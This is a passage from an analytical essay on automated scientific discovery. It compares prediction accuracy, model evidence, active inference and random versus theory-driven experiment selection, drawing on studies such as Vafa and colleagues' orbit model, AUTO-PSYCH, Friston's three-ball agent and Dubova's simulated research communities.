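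King and Zenil accept part of the objection. Like Battleday and Gershman, they observe that AlphaFold did little to explain how proteins fold. They also warn that funding for basic research on molecular dynamics may fall if people consider protein folding solved.

### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

No real system predicts perfectly, so it matters whether one that predicts very well also learns the theory behind its data. Planetary motion is an old test case. BACON's designers claimed that it had rediscovered Kepler's laws, but King and Zenil note that, unlike Kepler, it worked from data that people had in effect cleaned up.

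Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested a foundation model, a model trained once on a large body of data and then adapted to many tasks. They used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each, recording the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next position in each sequence.

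The model's forecasts for solar systems it had never seen accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. That figure slightly overstates the model's skill, because planets move only a short way between observations. But compared with a forecast that the planets would not move, the model's squared error was still about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead.

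Vafa and colleagues then tested what the model would infer from a small amount of new information. In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies form a state that determines everything else. The researchers made 100 small datasets whose answers were simple functions of that state, and trained a copy of the model a little further on each. If the model had organised its knowledge around the Newtonian state, it should have given similar answers for orbits in similar states. It often gave different ones, and it gave similar answers for orbits in very different states.

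The clearest test concerned gravity. By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of this force across thousands of solar systems. They then ran symbolic regression, a search for a formula that reproduces a set of numbers, on five samples of its predictions. It returned five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) and another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five did not contain the distance at all. As a control, the researchers gave a much simpler method the true state instead of the orbit, and from its predictions the search recovered Newton's law all five times.

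These formulas describe the model's behaviour after fine-tuning on forces, not laws found stored inside it. A formula search will return a formula for any set of numbers, so the five strange results may mean only that the force predictions were poor and scattered. In either case, the model had not learned a version of Newton's law that it could apply to a new task.

When a sun is far heavier than its planets, a planet's mass barely affects its orbit, so the model could hardly have learned the mass from positions, which might make the task unfair. The researchers addressed this in two ways. They gave the model two true force values from each test orbit, which left only the distance to vary. They also trained a second model on pairs of bodies with similar masses. Its predictions yielded F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which correctly falls with distance but is still wrong.

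Such models may instead learn just enough to make their predictions, as networks trained on the board game Othello did. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict the next move in transcripts of 20 million games, until the move each network ranked highest was legal more than 99% of the time. When they fine-tuned a network to draw the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, yet the legal moves on the board it drew frequently matched those on the real one.

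### Whether better tests would catch the failure

A defender of prediction can point out that Vafa and colleagues found the model's flaw by testing more of its predictions. The model predicted positions well but forces badly. Newton's theory predicts both correctly, along with tides and falling apples, so a broader test would have ranked it first. On this view, accuracy is a sound objective, and the mistake was measuring it on one narrow task.

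The Othello results give this reply some support. The researchers fine-tuned networks on three new questions about the board, such as which player had more pieces. A transformer that had first learned to predict moves answered that question correctly 95.6% of the time, against 75.4% for one trained from scratch, so predicting moves had taught it a good deal about the board. Networks that tracked the state of the board more closely also tended to do better on the new questions, although the study compared only five network designs.

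However, someone has to choose the additional tests, and Vafa and colleagues could do so because they already knew Newton's law. They acknowledge that their method requires a proposed theory to test the model against. In an unsettled field, researchers don't know which quantity corresponds to force, and they may mistake a narrow test for a broad one.

The range of explanations a system can consider matters too. The researchers point to a 2023 study by Lemos and colleagues, who did recover Newton's law of gravity from orbital data, but with a network that already had Newton's laws of motion built in. A prediction objective may be enough to find the missing part of a theory when the designers have supplied the rest.

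### AUTO-PSYCH

*AUTO-PSYCH* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that accepts or rejects theories based on their predictions and collects its own data from people. The system studies why some sequences of coin flips look more random than others. Participants see two sequences and choose the one that looks more random. A fair coin is as likely to give HTHTHTHT as HTTHHHTH, but most people think the first looks less random.

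Each theory is a short program that gives the probability of each choice. The system starts with four theories from the psychological literature. In each round, a language model proposes 100 to 300 pairs of sequences, and the system selects about 32 by expected information gain. It then publishes the experiment online, recruits 40 participants, fits each theory to their answers and scores it. One language model looks for patterns in the data that the leading theory does not reproduce, and another writes new theories to account for them.

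A theory with adjustable parameters can look accurate simply because the system tuned it to the data it is predicting. To guard against this, the system estimates the probability the theory would have given each recorded choice after learning from all the others. It then computes a logarithmic score by adding up the logarithms of these probabilities, and subtracts a small penalty for every line of code.

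The researchers first checked whether the system could recover a theory they had hidden from it. They removed one of the four starting theories and used it to generate artificial answers. They also invented four "alien" theories that people are unlikely to follow, such as one in which sequences with longer runs of heads or tails look more random. Over five repetitions of each test, the system consistently found a theory closer to the hidden one than the best of its starting theories was. It was much less reliable without the step that criticises and revises theories. The researchers measured closeness by comparing answers for every pair of sequences up to eight flips long, so a theory that gave the same answers through a different mechanism would also have passed.

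They then ran the whole process three times with human participants, and each run produced a theory that beat the four from the literature. On the pooled data of about 11,000 choices, the best new theory scored −7,152 and the best old one −7,282. The gap of 130 is almost seven times its standard error. The winning score is about −0.65 per choice, compared with −0.69 for a forecaster who always says 50%. People's choices are inconsistent, which limits how well any theory can predict them, and the winning theory accounted for 83% of the variation that any theory could have explained. The third run was less convincing, because when the researchers tested its winner on the data from the other two runs, its lead over the best old theory was barely larger than the standard error.

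The runs also disagreed about how people judge randomness. In the winning theories from the first two runs, people compare each sequence with a mental prototype of randomness, while in the third run's winner they weigh how likely a fair coin was to produce the sequence, compared with a more regular process. All the winners made similar predictions. On the pooled data, the best prototype theory beat the third run's winner by 102 in logarithmic score, about six times the standard error, so accuracy can distinguish such theories when there is enough data. A psychologist who had looked at only the third run would have seen the lower-scoring theory win. Prystawski and colleagues add that even the best-fitting theory may not satisfy psychologists as an explanation.

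### Why accuracy is a poor guide to experiments

AUTO-PSYCH judges theories by accuracy but does not choose experiments that way. Suppose all its theories agree that 99% of people will find HTTHHTHT more random than HHHHHHHH. If the system forecasts 99%, its expected logarithmic score is −0.06. Now suppose that, for another pair, two equally credible theories make opposite and confident predictions. The system has to forecast 50%, so its expected score is only −0.69. If it chose experiments to maximise its accuracy, it would run the first, which can't distinguish the theories, instead of the second, which would almost decide between them.

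Expected information gain is the entropy of the result minus the entropy that remains when the hypothesis is known. The expected logarithmic score of an honest forecast is the negative of the result's entropy. A system that seeks accuracy therefore tries to reduce the entropy of the result, which a system that seeks information would, other things equal, try to increase. The accuracy-seeking system would follow a confirmation strategy, testing theories where they are already sure to succeed. The same incentive would distort its choice of questions, since eclipses are easier to forecast than earthquakes. An agent that acts to make its own predictions come true has a similar reason to prefer predictable surroundings.

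Krenn and Champion describe game-playing agents that are instead rewarded for taking actions whose consequences they cannot predict well. Such agents learn to play many computer games without relying on the game's score. In a laboratory, however, a system rewarded this way would keep earning reward for tossing a coin, because the result stays unpredictable however often the system repeats the toss.

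A better solution is for people to choose a set of test cases in advance and score the system on how accurately it forecasts their outcomes. The system then selects the experiments that it expects to improve those forecasts most. Under the logarithmic score, the expected improvement from an experiment is the mutual information between its result and the test outcomes. Unlike plain information gain, this objective does not reward the system for distinguishing between variants of a hypothesis that all predict the same test outcomes. But the experiments it selects depend on the test cases people choose. If these covered only the future positions of planets, the system would have little reason to measure a force.

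## A simulated reasoner that maximises model evidence

Model evidence measures how probable a model made the data before anyone fitted it to them. Computing it requires only the data already in hand, whereas scoring a system on future cases requires somebody to choose the cases. Statisticians have long used model evidence to compare theories. The neuroscientist Karl Friston gives it a much larger role in active inference, a theory on which perceiving, learning, choosing a theory and acting all serve to maximise the evidence for an agent's model of the world. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025) applies this theory to a simulated agent that has to discover the hidden rule of a small game.

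### Seven heads in ten tosses

Suppose a coin lands heads seven times in ten tosses, in a particular order. One model is that the coin is fair. The other is that its probability of heads is unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally probable beforehand. Under the fair-coin model, the probability of this sequence is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.00098.

For a coin with a known bias b towards heads, the probability would be b⁷(1 − b)³. The evidence for the unknown-bias model is the average of this expression over all values of b:

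∫ b⁷(1 − b)³ db = 7! × 3! / 11! ≈ 0.00076, with b running from 0 to 1.

The best-fitting bias is 0.7, and it gives the sequence a probability of 0.0022, more than twice what the fair coin gives. The flexible model therefore fits better, but it has less evidence because its average includes values such as 0.1 and 0.2, under which seven heads would be extremely unlikely. If the two models were equally probable at the start, the fair coin now has a probability of 56%.

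The same result follows from counting. Ten tosses can come out in 1,024 ways, and each model has a total probability of 1 to spread over them. The fair coin spreads it evenly. The unknown-bias model puts 1/11 on ten heads and 1/11 on ten tails, which uses up 18% of its total on two sequences and leaves less for mixed ones. Comparing models by evidence therefore favours the simpler of two explanations that both fit, a version of Occam's razor, without an explicit penalty for parameters. More lopsided data favour the unknown-bias model. Eight heads in ten would have given it twice the evidence of the fair coin, and 70 heads in 100 more than 400 times as much.

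*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) gives a historical example. Early in the twentieth century, astronomers tried to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit with an unseen planet, orbiting debris or a change to Newton's law. Einstein's general relativity could accommodate hardly any orbit except the one they observed. In 1991, Jefferys and Berger found that this gave general relativity much higher model evidence than its rivals.

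### A running record of forecasts

Evidence is also a sum of forecasting scores. The probability of a whole sequence is the probability of the first result, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log evidence = log p(1st result) + log p(2nd, given the 1st) + log p(3rd, given the first two) + …

After h heads in n tosses, the unknown-bias model gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) on the next toss. If the tosses came in the order HHTHHTHHTH, the model gave the first head a probability of 1/2 and the second 2/3. It gave the first tail only 1/4, because both earlier tosses were heads. The ten probabilities multiply to 0.00076, which is the model's evidence for this sequence. Its natural logarithm is −7.19, compared with −6.93 for the fair-coin model, which gave every toss a probability of 1/2.

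Each term in the log evidence is a logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule, for a forecast made before the model is given the outcome. This makes evidence hard to inflate by adjusting parameters afterwards. However, the total includes forecasts from the first observation onward, when a flexible model has had no data to learn from, and these early forecasts count as much as the late ones.

The coin example shows how this can mislead. After the ten tosses, the unknown-bias model gives the next head a probability of 2/3. If the true bias is 0.7, that forecast will score better on average than the fair coin's 1/2, even though the unknown-bias model has less evidence. If the coin is fair, the ranking reverses, and ten tosses aren't enough to tell which is true.

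### Where evidence and accuracy part

Lotfi and colleagues built a case in which the disagreement lasts much longer. They generated noisy data from a curve made of waves at nine frequencies, and compared a model with all nine frequencies to one with only three. Both models had the same broad prior for the size of each wave. After 100 data points, the nine-frequency model followed the true curve much better, but its log evidence was lower, at 28.9 compared with 53.8 for the three-frequency model.

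After 50 points, the larger model was already better at forecasting the next one, but it had lost so much on the early points that its total stayed behind until it had seen 297. A system that accepted the theory with the most evidence would have chosen the worse forecaster throughout that stretch. The prior was partly to blame. The researchers had written the process that generated the data, so they knew that high-frequency waves tended to be small. When they built this into the nine-frequency model, it did well with few data and with many.

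Their partial remedy was to drop the early terms from the sum, so that it covers only the forecasts a model makes after learning from some of the data. Andreas Kirsch examined this remedy in *On Bayesian Model Selection*, a 2024 post on the blog of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. He agrees that full evidence is rarely the right measure for selecting a model, but points out that the shortened sum is close to cross-validation, the older practice of testing a model on data held back from training. He uses a small regression problem to show that all of these measures can fail to identify the model that will forecast best. He also notes that Occam's razor can justify several measures, so it can't be the reason for choosing evidence over the others.

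A system that writes its own theories can also raise its model evidence by fitting a theory to data it has already seen. For example, a third model of the coin could assign probability 1 to the observed sequence, HHTHHTHHTH. Its evidence would be 1, the highest possible, but it would offer nothing useful about the eleventh toss. Lotfi and colleagues warn that widening the search for higher evidence can lead to this kind of overfitting. Evidence protects against complicated theories only when somebody fixes the priors before looking at the data or penalises choosing them afterwards. AUTO-PSYCH applies such a penalty to every line of code.

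### Complexity minus accuracy

Computing evidence means averaging over every possible setting of a model's parameters, which is easy for one coin and hopeless for most models of scientific interest. Active inference therefore works with variational free energy, a quantity borrowed from physics by way of machine learning. An agent can calculate it for any belief it might hold about the parameters:

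free energy = complexity − accuracy.

Complexity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the agent's belief and its prior. Accuracy is the log probability of the data, averaged over the belief. Free energy is never lower than minus the log evidence, and it reaches that value when the belief is the exact posterior. For the coin, in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits), the figures are:

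| Model and belief | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0 | −6.93 | 6.93 |
| Unknown bias, belief unchanged by the tosses | 0 | −10.00 | 10.00 |
| Unknown bias, exact posterior | 0.64 | −6.55 | 7.19 |

An agent that ignored the tosses would have a free energy of 10. Learning from them lowers it to 7.19, the lowest value any belief about the bias can give under this model. The fair-coin model remains better, with a free energy of 6.93, because the unknown-bias model is more accurate by 0.38 but more complex by 0.64. Minimising free energy therefore both finds the right belief within a model and chooses between models.

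Murphy (2025) says in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of that field, that active inference has its own terms for standard machine learning concepts. Minimising free energy, he says, is the same as variational inference, a common method of approximating a posterior. This part of the theory is therefore not in much dispute.

### A rule for action

Variational free energy scores beliefs about data that have already arrived. An agent that is deciding what to do has no data yet from the actions it is considering, so Friston and colleagues score each plan by its expected free energy:

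G(plan) = − expected information gain about states
− expected information gain about parameters
− expected information gain about models
− expected log probability of preferred outcomes.

The agent favours plans with a low G. States are the temporary facts of a situation, such as whether the vial on the bench is contaminated. Parameters are lasting regularities, such as how often contaminated vials spoil a reaction. A model is a whole account of how things work, such as one in which contamination spoils reactions or one in which temperature does. Each of the three gains applies Lindley's measure to one of these kinds of unknown. The 2025 paper adds the gain about models to earlier versions of active inference.

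The last term contains the agent's preferences. Active inference expresses them as prior probabilities, so the more an agent prefers an outcome, the more likely that outcome is under its prior. In the game, the designers assigned a relative log probability of 2 to correct feedback, 0 to no feedback and −6 to incorrect feedback. The agent's prior is therefore that it will be correct 88% of the time, hear nothing 12% of the time and be wrong 0.03% of the time. Murphy shows that any reward function can take this form, by making each outcome's prior probability proportional to the exponential of its reward.

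In *Active Inference with People*, Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison (2026) describe the formula as combining two older ones, expected information gain and the expected utility that decision theorists maximise. Without preferences, it reduces to expected information gain. They used it to run experiments on 200 people and on simulated participants. In a test of ability, choosing each question with the formula cut the number of questions needed by 30 to 40%. In a search for the best of several treatments, it identified the best one up to three times as accurately as a fixed design. Most of the benefit in the ability test presumably comes from information gain, since such a test needs no preferred answers. Gautheron and colleagues call the combined score a heuristic for choosing one step at a time, and they concede that planning whole sequences of treatments would generally do better when it is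 computationally feasible.

### The three-ball game

The agent built by Friston and colleagues faces three balls, at the left, centre and right, each red, green or blue. It can see only the ball it is looking at. On each move it may shift its gaze and may also name a colour, and it then learns whether the colour was correct. A trial lasts six time steps, after which new colours appear at random.

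If the centre ball is green, the correct answer is green. If it is red, the correct answer is the colour of the left ball, and if it is blue, the colour of the right ball. An agent that knows this rule looks at the centre first, looks to one side if necessary, and then repeats the correct answer until the trial ends. The simulated agent doesn't know the rule at the start, but it knows everything else about the game, including how its gaze moves and that the balls keep their colours during a trial.

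It also has a list of candidate rules. The game has 432 combinations of ball colours, gaze and answer, and if each could be right or wrong independently, there would be 2⁴³² possible rules. Friston and colleagues used symmetry to narrow these down. In every rule they allowed, one ball is a cue whose colour determines which ball has the correct colour. There are three possible cues and 27 ways to link the cue's three colours to the three positions, which makes 81 rules. A few of these coincide, since "always the left ball" is the same rule whichever ball is the cue.

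The agent starts with the average of all 81 rules and keeps a running count of which combinations led to which feedback. From these counts, it can use Bayesian model reduction to estimate the evidence for every rule without reprocessing the whole history. During this phase its preferences are flat, meaning it doesn't favour being right over being wrong, so it picks whichever look or answer it expects to give the most information.

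The agent commits to the best rule when the log odds of that rule against all the others together exceed 16 nats, or about 9 million to 1. It then replaces its earlier beliefs with that rule and adopts its preference for correct answers. In the run the paper describes in detail, this happened on the 18th trial. Until then the agent had named a colour on almost every move, whether or not it was correct, but afterwards it made no mistakes.

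### What the information terms contributed

Friston and colleagues ran 64 games, then repeated them with the same ball colours after removing parts of the objective. The score is correct answers minus incorrect ones.

| Information the agent sought | Mean trials to discovery | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| About states, parameters and models | 19.4 | 150 |
| About states only | 28.5 | 89 |
| None | No discovery in about half the games | 51 |

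Seeking information about parameters and models shortened the search in all but five games. With all three kinds of information, the agent most often needed about 14 trials. A couple of games took only nine, and some took more than 40. No agent could be sure of the rule in fewer than three trials, because the centre ball has to appear in each of its three colours first.

These results are good evidence that looking for informative outcomes speeds up discovery in this game. They are weaker evidence for the new term, the information gain about models, because the 64-game comparison removed it together with the gain about parameters. Friston and colleagues removed it alone only in a single sequence of 32 trials, which ended with two rules still in contention. They suggest that the gain about parameters is enough to eliminate most rules, and that the gain about models helps decide between the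 last few. This explanation is plausible, but a single sequence isn't enough to establish it.

The agent with no information terms is also a weak baseline. Its preferences were flat too, so it acted at random until it happened to collect enough evidence to commit. The study does not compare the full agent with any other method of finding rules. Until the full agent commits, it is in effect maximising expected information gain, as Lindley proposed, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well the agent would balance learning against reward.

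In one of the 64 games, the agent committed to a wrong rule after only six trials. Friston and colleagues treat this as a risk that remains even with a strict threshold, and they compare it to a tendency to jump to conclusions that researchers have studied in people with schizophrenia. But the failure is surprising, because if the odds of 9 million to 1 had been exact, such a mistake should have occurred in fewer than one game in 100,000. The likely cause is that the agent scores the rules afterwards from accumulated counts, a shortcut that Friston and colleagues describe as an approximation to inferring the rule directly. These counts depend on guesses about balls the agent has not looked at. An evidence score can therefore greatly overstate the support for a wrong theory, even when the true theory is among the candidates.

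### Whether one quantity is enough

The three-ball study uses two formulas that treat a change of belief in opposite ways, although the appeal of active inference is that a single principle appears to cover all of inquiry. The divergence between the new belief and the old one is complexity in variational free energy, where it counts against a model, and the average of the same divergence is information gain in expected free energy, where it counts in favour of a plan. For example, the ten coin tosses shift the belief about the bias by 0.64 nats. A reasoner comparing models would count that shift against the unknown-bias model, while a reasoner deciding whether to toss the coin would count it as a benefit.

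Each treatment makes sense for its own decision. A theory that needed a lot of adjustment predicted the data poorly, while an experiment that will lead to a lot of adjustment is worth running. Friston and colleagues derive both formulas from the same general theory, so they would probably not accept that these are two objectives. An engineer would still have to program both and decide when the system uses each.

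The designers also had to set the threshold and the preferences. The size of the preference numbers determines how much reward the agent will give up for a nat of information, so doubling them all would halve the value of learning relative to reward. A blind guess is wrong two times in three, which with the chosen values gives it an expected preference of −3.3, compared with 0 for saying nothing. Feedback on the guess provides at most 0.69 nats of information about the rule. Information gained about parameters would add some value, but an agent with these preferences from the start might well have kept silent. The designers avoided this by turning the preferences on only after the agent had chosen a rule, which neither formula requires.

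Most importantly, Friston and colleagues supplied the list of possible rules. Picking one rule out of 2⁴³² takes 432 bits. The symmetry constraint cut the list to 81, which left 6.3 bits for the agent to find, so nearly all of the narrowing happened before the first trial. They took their inspiration from ARC-AGI-3, a set of games in which the player has to work out the rules unaided. They say their method addresses only a small part of that challenge, because it assumes an agent that already understands how the game works. They also don't claim that their way of listing rules would suit every problem.

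The study does not show what would happen if the true rule were missing. The threshold compares the best rule with the other 80, so a poor rule could pass it just by being better than the rest. Unlike CARTOGRAPH, the three-ball agent does not check for misfit, and it stops weighing the alternatives once it commits to a rule.

### The dark room

An agent using active inference maximises the evidence for its model, which means avoiding observations that the model makes improbable, or surprises. The best-known objection is that the least surprising place for such an agent would seem to be a dark, silent room where nothing ever happens. Animals don't look for such rooms and stay there, and a research system that made its observations perfectly predictable by measuring the same empty vial for ever would be useless.

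Friston, the computer scientist Chris Thornton and the philosopher Andy Clark replied in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012) that surprise depends on the agent's model. Evolution has equipped animals to expect food, warmth and a changing environment, so an animal in a dark room soon enters a state that its model makes very improbable, such as starving. A dark room would be unsurprising only to a creature adapted to living in one.

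In the three-ball game, the equivalent of staying in a dark room is to name no colour and hear nothing. Once the agent has chosen a rule, it adopts preferences under which hearing nothing has a prior probability of 12% and a surprise of 2.1 nats, while a correct answer has a surprise of only 0.13 nats. The agent therefore answers. If the designers had made hearing nothing the most probable outcome, the same principle would have led the agent not to answer.

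The reply removes the contradiction by showing that an agent can avoid surprise and still explore, provided that its prior includes the right expectations. Evolution may have provided these for animals, but somebody has to write them down for a machine, and the principle of avoiding surprise doesn't determine what to write.

The information terms also give an agent a reason to leave an empty room, because it soon learns everything it can there and can learn more elsewhere. They account for all of the three-ball agent's exploration before it commits, when its preferences are flat. A laboratory system could work the same way while its task is to find something out. Giving it preferences about results at that stage would be risky. If its designers made it prefer positive findings, it would choose experiments partly for their chance of producing one.

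## A simulated scientific community in which random experiments won

The three-ball agent could look for informative experiments because its list of rules included the true one. Scientists rarely have such a list. In *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman simulated groups of researchers whose theories could only approximate the world, and compared seven ways of choosing the next experiment. The groups that chose at random ended up with the most accurate theories. The study was available as a preprint by 2022. The journal *Collective Intelligence* published it in February 2026, according to the Santa Fe Institute news release *Reassessing the scientific method* (2026).

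### A world of clusters

The simulated world is a set of points, each with 20 or 100 measurable properties. The points form 2, 10 or 30 clusters with a bell-shaped spread in every direction. Dubova and her co-authors suggest picturing an alien species whose members differ in height, weight, brain size and memory. Some properties rise and fall together, others are unrelated, and the pattern can differ between clusters.

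To run an experiment, an agent fixes one property at a value of its choice. The simulation then draws the other properties at random from the part of the world that has this value. The agent records either all the properties or half of them, depending on the condition.

An agent's theory is an autoencoder, a neural network that passes its input through a narrow layer and is trained to rebuild it. The narrow layer has three or six units, so the agent must summarise up to 100 measurements in that many numbers. If height and weight rise together, one number can represent both. The reconstruction error is the distance between the original input and the rebuilt version, and a lower error means a better theory. This much compression nearly always loses information, so the agent is choosing among theories that are all somewhat wrong.

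The agents worked in groups of five or ten and shared observations or theories under one of seven schemes. A simulation ended when the group had collected 300 observations.

### The seven strategies

Most of the strategies came from philosophers' accounts of how scientists do or should choose experiments.

- Confirmation: the agent picks an earlier observation that its theory explains well and samples near it. Ludwik Fleck and Thomas Kuhn thought scientists usually run experiments whose results they already expect.
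- Falsification: the agent samples near an observation that its theory explains badly, in the spirit of Karl Popper.
- Disagreement: two agents pool their data, and one samples near an observation on which their theories differ widely. This stands for the crucial experiment, which decides between rival theories.
- Two hybrids: disagreement combined with confirmation, and disagreement combined with falsification.
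- Novelty: the agent draws up 500 possible experiments and runs the one farthest from anything it has seen.
- Random: the agent picks a property and a value by chance.

Except under the random strategy, agents started with ten random observations and went on choosing at random 10% of the time.

### Good theories of the wrong data

Dubova and colleagues scored each theory twice, once on the data the agents had collected and once on 10,000 fresh points from the ground truth. They ran 9,060 simulations and used a regression to separate the effect of the strategy from that of group size, the number of clusters and the other settings. The table gives each strategy's error compared with random choice, so negative numbers are better.

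| Strategy | Error on the agents' own data | Error on the ground truth |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | −433 | +1,228 |
| Disagreement and confirmation | −431 | +720 |
| Disagreement | −405 | +667 |
| Disagreement and falsification | −282 | +582 |
| Falsification | −276 | +657 |
| Novelty | +158 | +262 |

Compared with random choice, all five theory-driven strategies produced theories that explained the agents' own data better but the ground truth worse. The 95% confidence intervals are about ±41 for the agents' own data and ±113 for the ground truth. Confirmation is therefore clearly the worst, but the other four are too close to rank with confidence. Novelty did about as well as random choice in some analyses and worse in others.

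The agents could not have discovered this, because they saw only their own data. A research system that graded its experiment policy by error on its own data would prefer confirmation and rank random choice near the bottom. Across all the simulations, groups with a lower error on their own data also tended to have a lower error on the world (a rank correlation of 0.35), presumably in part because a complicated world raises both errors. Error on own data may still help to compare two groups that use the same strategy, but it is misleading for comparing strategies.

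The researchers looked for conditions that would reverse the result. They expected novelty to help at the very start, when any new region is informative, so they ran 4,191 simulations that began with a single random observation. Novelty never pulled ahead, and it was measurably behind by the time a group had 40 to 60 observations. The ranking also stayed the same in another 8,906 simulations, where each agent trained on 10, 50 or 100 random observations before choosing its own, in case theory-driven choice needed a decent theory to start from.

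### How the data became too easy

A confirming agent samples where its theory already works, trains on the results, and then finds that the theory works there even better. Its observations were the least varied of any strategy and grew more alike with time. They were also the most representative, presumably because confirming agents stayed in the dense middle of a few clusters. The researchers measured how representative a sample was by how probable its points were under the ground truth. Novelty-seeking agents collected the most varied but least representative data, and random choice came second on both measures.

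More surprisingly, falsification also made the data easier to explain. An agent that returns to an old failure collects a batch of similar points and retrains on them, so its theory may come to cover the region where it failed. Meanwhile, the agent learns little about regions it has never visited.

### What the test favours

The test on fresh points favours random choice. The simulation draws these points in proportion to how common they are, so a theory does well if it describes ordinary cases from every part of the world. Random choice picks values uniformly, so it doesn't reproduce those proportions exactly, but it spreads an agent's data over everything the test covers. Dubova and colleagues describe their main result, that anyone who wants to know the whole should take an unbiased sample of it, as "quite straightforward".

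Scientists do not always want the theory that best predicts randomly chosen observations. Mercury's orbit departs very slightly from Newton's prediction, and a theory that accounted for the difference would have scored almost no better than Newton's on a test made of randomly chosen planetary positions. The test also penalises specialists. Groups of confirming agents ended up with the most diverse theories, and the researchers concede that such groups might do better if each agent were graded only on its own area.

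The theory-driven strategies are also crude. They rank observations the agents have already made, choose one, and sample near it along a single randomly chosen property. A disagreement-seeking agent therefore can't notice that two theories clash in a region the agents haven't observed. Adam, by contrast, worked out what each hypothesis predicted for experiments nobody had run. The results count against choosing experiments near past successes or failures, but we can conclude much less from them about expected information gain, which none of the agents computed. Dubova and colleagues accept that active learning can be faster when its assumptions hold, but consider it fragile because a scientist who starts from wrong assumptions is likely to be misled.

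Finally, the simulated world is small and favours random experiments. The agents know from the start which properties exist, every experiment costs the same, and every experiment samples a part of the space that contains data. In a chemistry laboratory, most random recipes would produce nothing of interest. In the yeast experiments by Adam's builders, random choice was by far the most expensive strategy. Dubova herself thinks it is too early for scientists to abandon carefully designed experiments, according to the Santa Fe Institute release.

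### A second test, with models of human behaviour

Musslick, Hewson and colleagues (2023), in *An Evaluation of Experimental Sampling Strategies for Autonomous Empirical Research*, repeated the comparison with worlds and theories closer to everyday psychology. Their simulated participants followed four published models of how people sort objects into categories, choose between gambles, name the ink colour of a printed colour word, and switch between tasks. The theory was always a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of experimental factors into a probability. The program started with ten evenly spaced experiments, then ran 50 rounds of ten, refitting the regression after each round. The researchers scored the regression on its average squared error over every permitted experiment, and repeated each combination of strategy and task 20 times.

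These strategies could search the whole range of experiments. The falsification strategy trained a small neural network to predict where the regression would be most wrong. Another strategy chose experiments on which two versions of the regression, one with interactions between factors and one without, made different predictions. A third chose experiments where the regression's predictions were least certain. The researchers also included novelty and random choice.

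In 16 comparisons, covering four strategies on four tasks, random choice won eight, lost one and was statistically indistinguishable in the other seven. Choosing experiments on which the two regressions disagreed did worse than random choice on every task, with an error 39% higher for sorting objects and 37% higher for task switching. Searching more widely therefore did not make theory-driven choice as good as random choice. But the regression without interactions was only a reference model, so experiments that distinguished the two models did not necessarily improve the one that the researchers scored.

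Falsification won on gambles, where it lowered the error from 0.395 to 0.386. This is a weak success because the regression was a poor theory of gambling under either strategy. Always predicting 50% would give an average squared error of at most 0.25.

Musslick and colleagues attribute the advantage of random choice to breadth, as Dubova and her co-authors did. Maps of the chosen experiments support this explanation, because the falsification and disagreement strategies concentrated on narrow regions. The statistical evidence is less convincing. Musslick and colleagues measured breadth by the variance of the results and found that it had a correlation of 0.51 with final error. At face value, this means that more varied results went with larger errors. The correlation is probably positive because they pooled four tasks that differ in both variance and error. The strategy that sought out uncertain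 answers also produced results with very little variance, yet its error matched that of random choice on three of the four tasks.

### Random samples of what?

Sampling experiments at random still takes judgement, because someone has to define the set of possible experiments to sample from. Jessica raised this problem soon after the preprint appeared, in *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. In her example, a researcher who studies how well people read charts would need a list of all the chart types, tasks and datasets that matter in order to choose experiments at random, and that list would already reflect a theory of what matters.

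Jessica nevertheless found the worry behind the study plausible. In her field, people complain that design rules for charts fit a narrow class of perception experiments too closely. As a middle course, she suggests sampling from a defined population, an idea the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has used to criticise research on overconfidence. Psychologists had asked trick questions, such as whether Rome or New York is further south (New York is). A fairer test would draw its questions from a defined population, such as all pairs of large cities.

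In the comments, Gelman wondered whether the authors were just being contrarian, since scientists normally start from a theory and look for an experiment that could refute it. Another commenter replied with an example from economics, where researchers disagreed about whether Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept of game theory, predicts how people play. Believers kept choosing games in which it predicts well and sceptics chose games in which it predicts badly, until somebody proposed testing it on randomly selected games. Dubova added that she and her co-authors had expected falsification and crucial experiments to win, but found no context in which theory-guided agents developed better theories.

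One commenter objected that random choice would fail with radios that hop between frequencies in a prearranged pattern. Anyone who does not know the pattern hears only noise, so listening at random would produce a representative sample of the airwaves without revealing that there was a message.

### When the true theory is on the list

Targeted experiments have a clear advantage when a researcher must pick the true theory from a known list. Suppose two quantities, X and Y, rise and fall together. One model says that X causes Y, the other that Y causes X, and both reproduce the existing data exactly. More observations of the same kind won't distinguish the models, even if the researcher selects those observations at random. But if she sets X herself, Y will change under the first model but not under the second.

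Eslami (2026) works through a case like this in *Adversarial Causal Intervention Falsification* and turns it into a general procedure. The system keeps every causal model consistent with the data so far. It chooses the intervention on which some pair of surviving models disagrees most, after subtracting a penalty for cost, and then discards the models that the result contradicts. If an affordable intervention can always split the survivors into two groups of similar size, the number of rounds grows only logarithmically with the number of models. With perfectly even splits and clear results, 64 models would take six rounds. Some sets of models don't allow even splits, and if each intervention could eliminate only one model, the same 64 might take 63 rounds.

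Eslami assumes that the true model is among the candidates. The agents in Dubova's simulation had no such guarantee. They also could not intervene in this sense, because fixing a property only selected points that already had that value.

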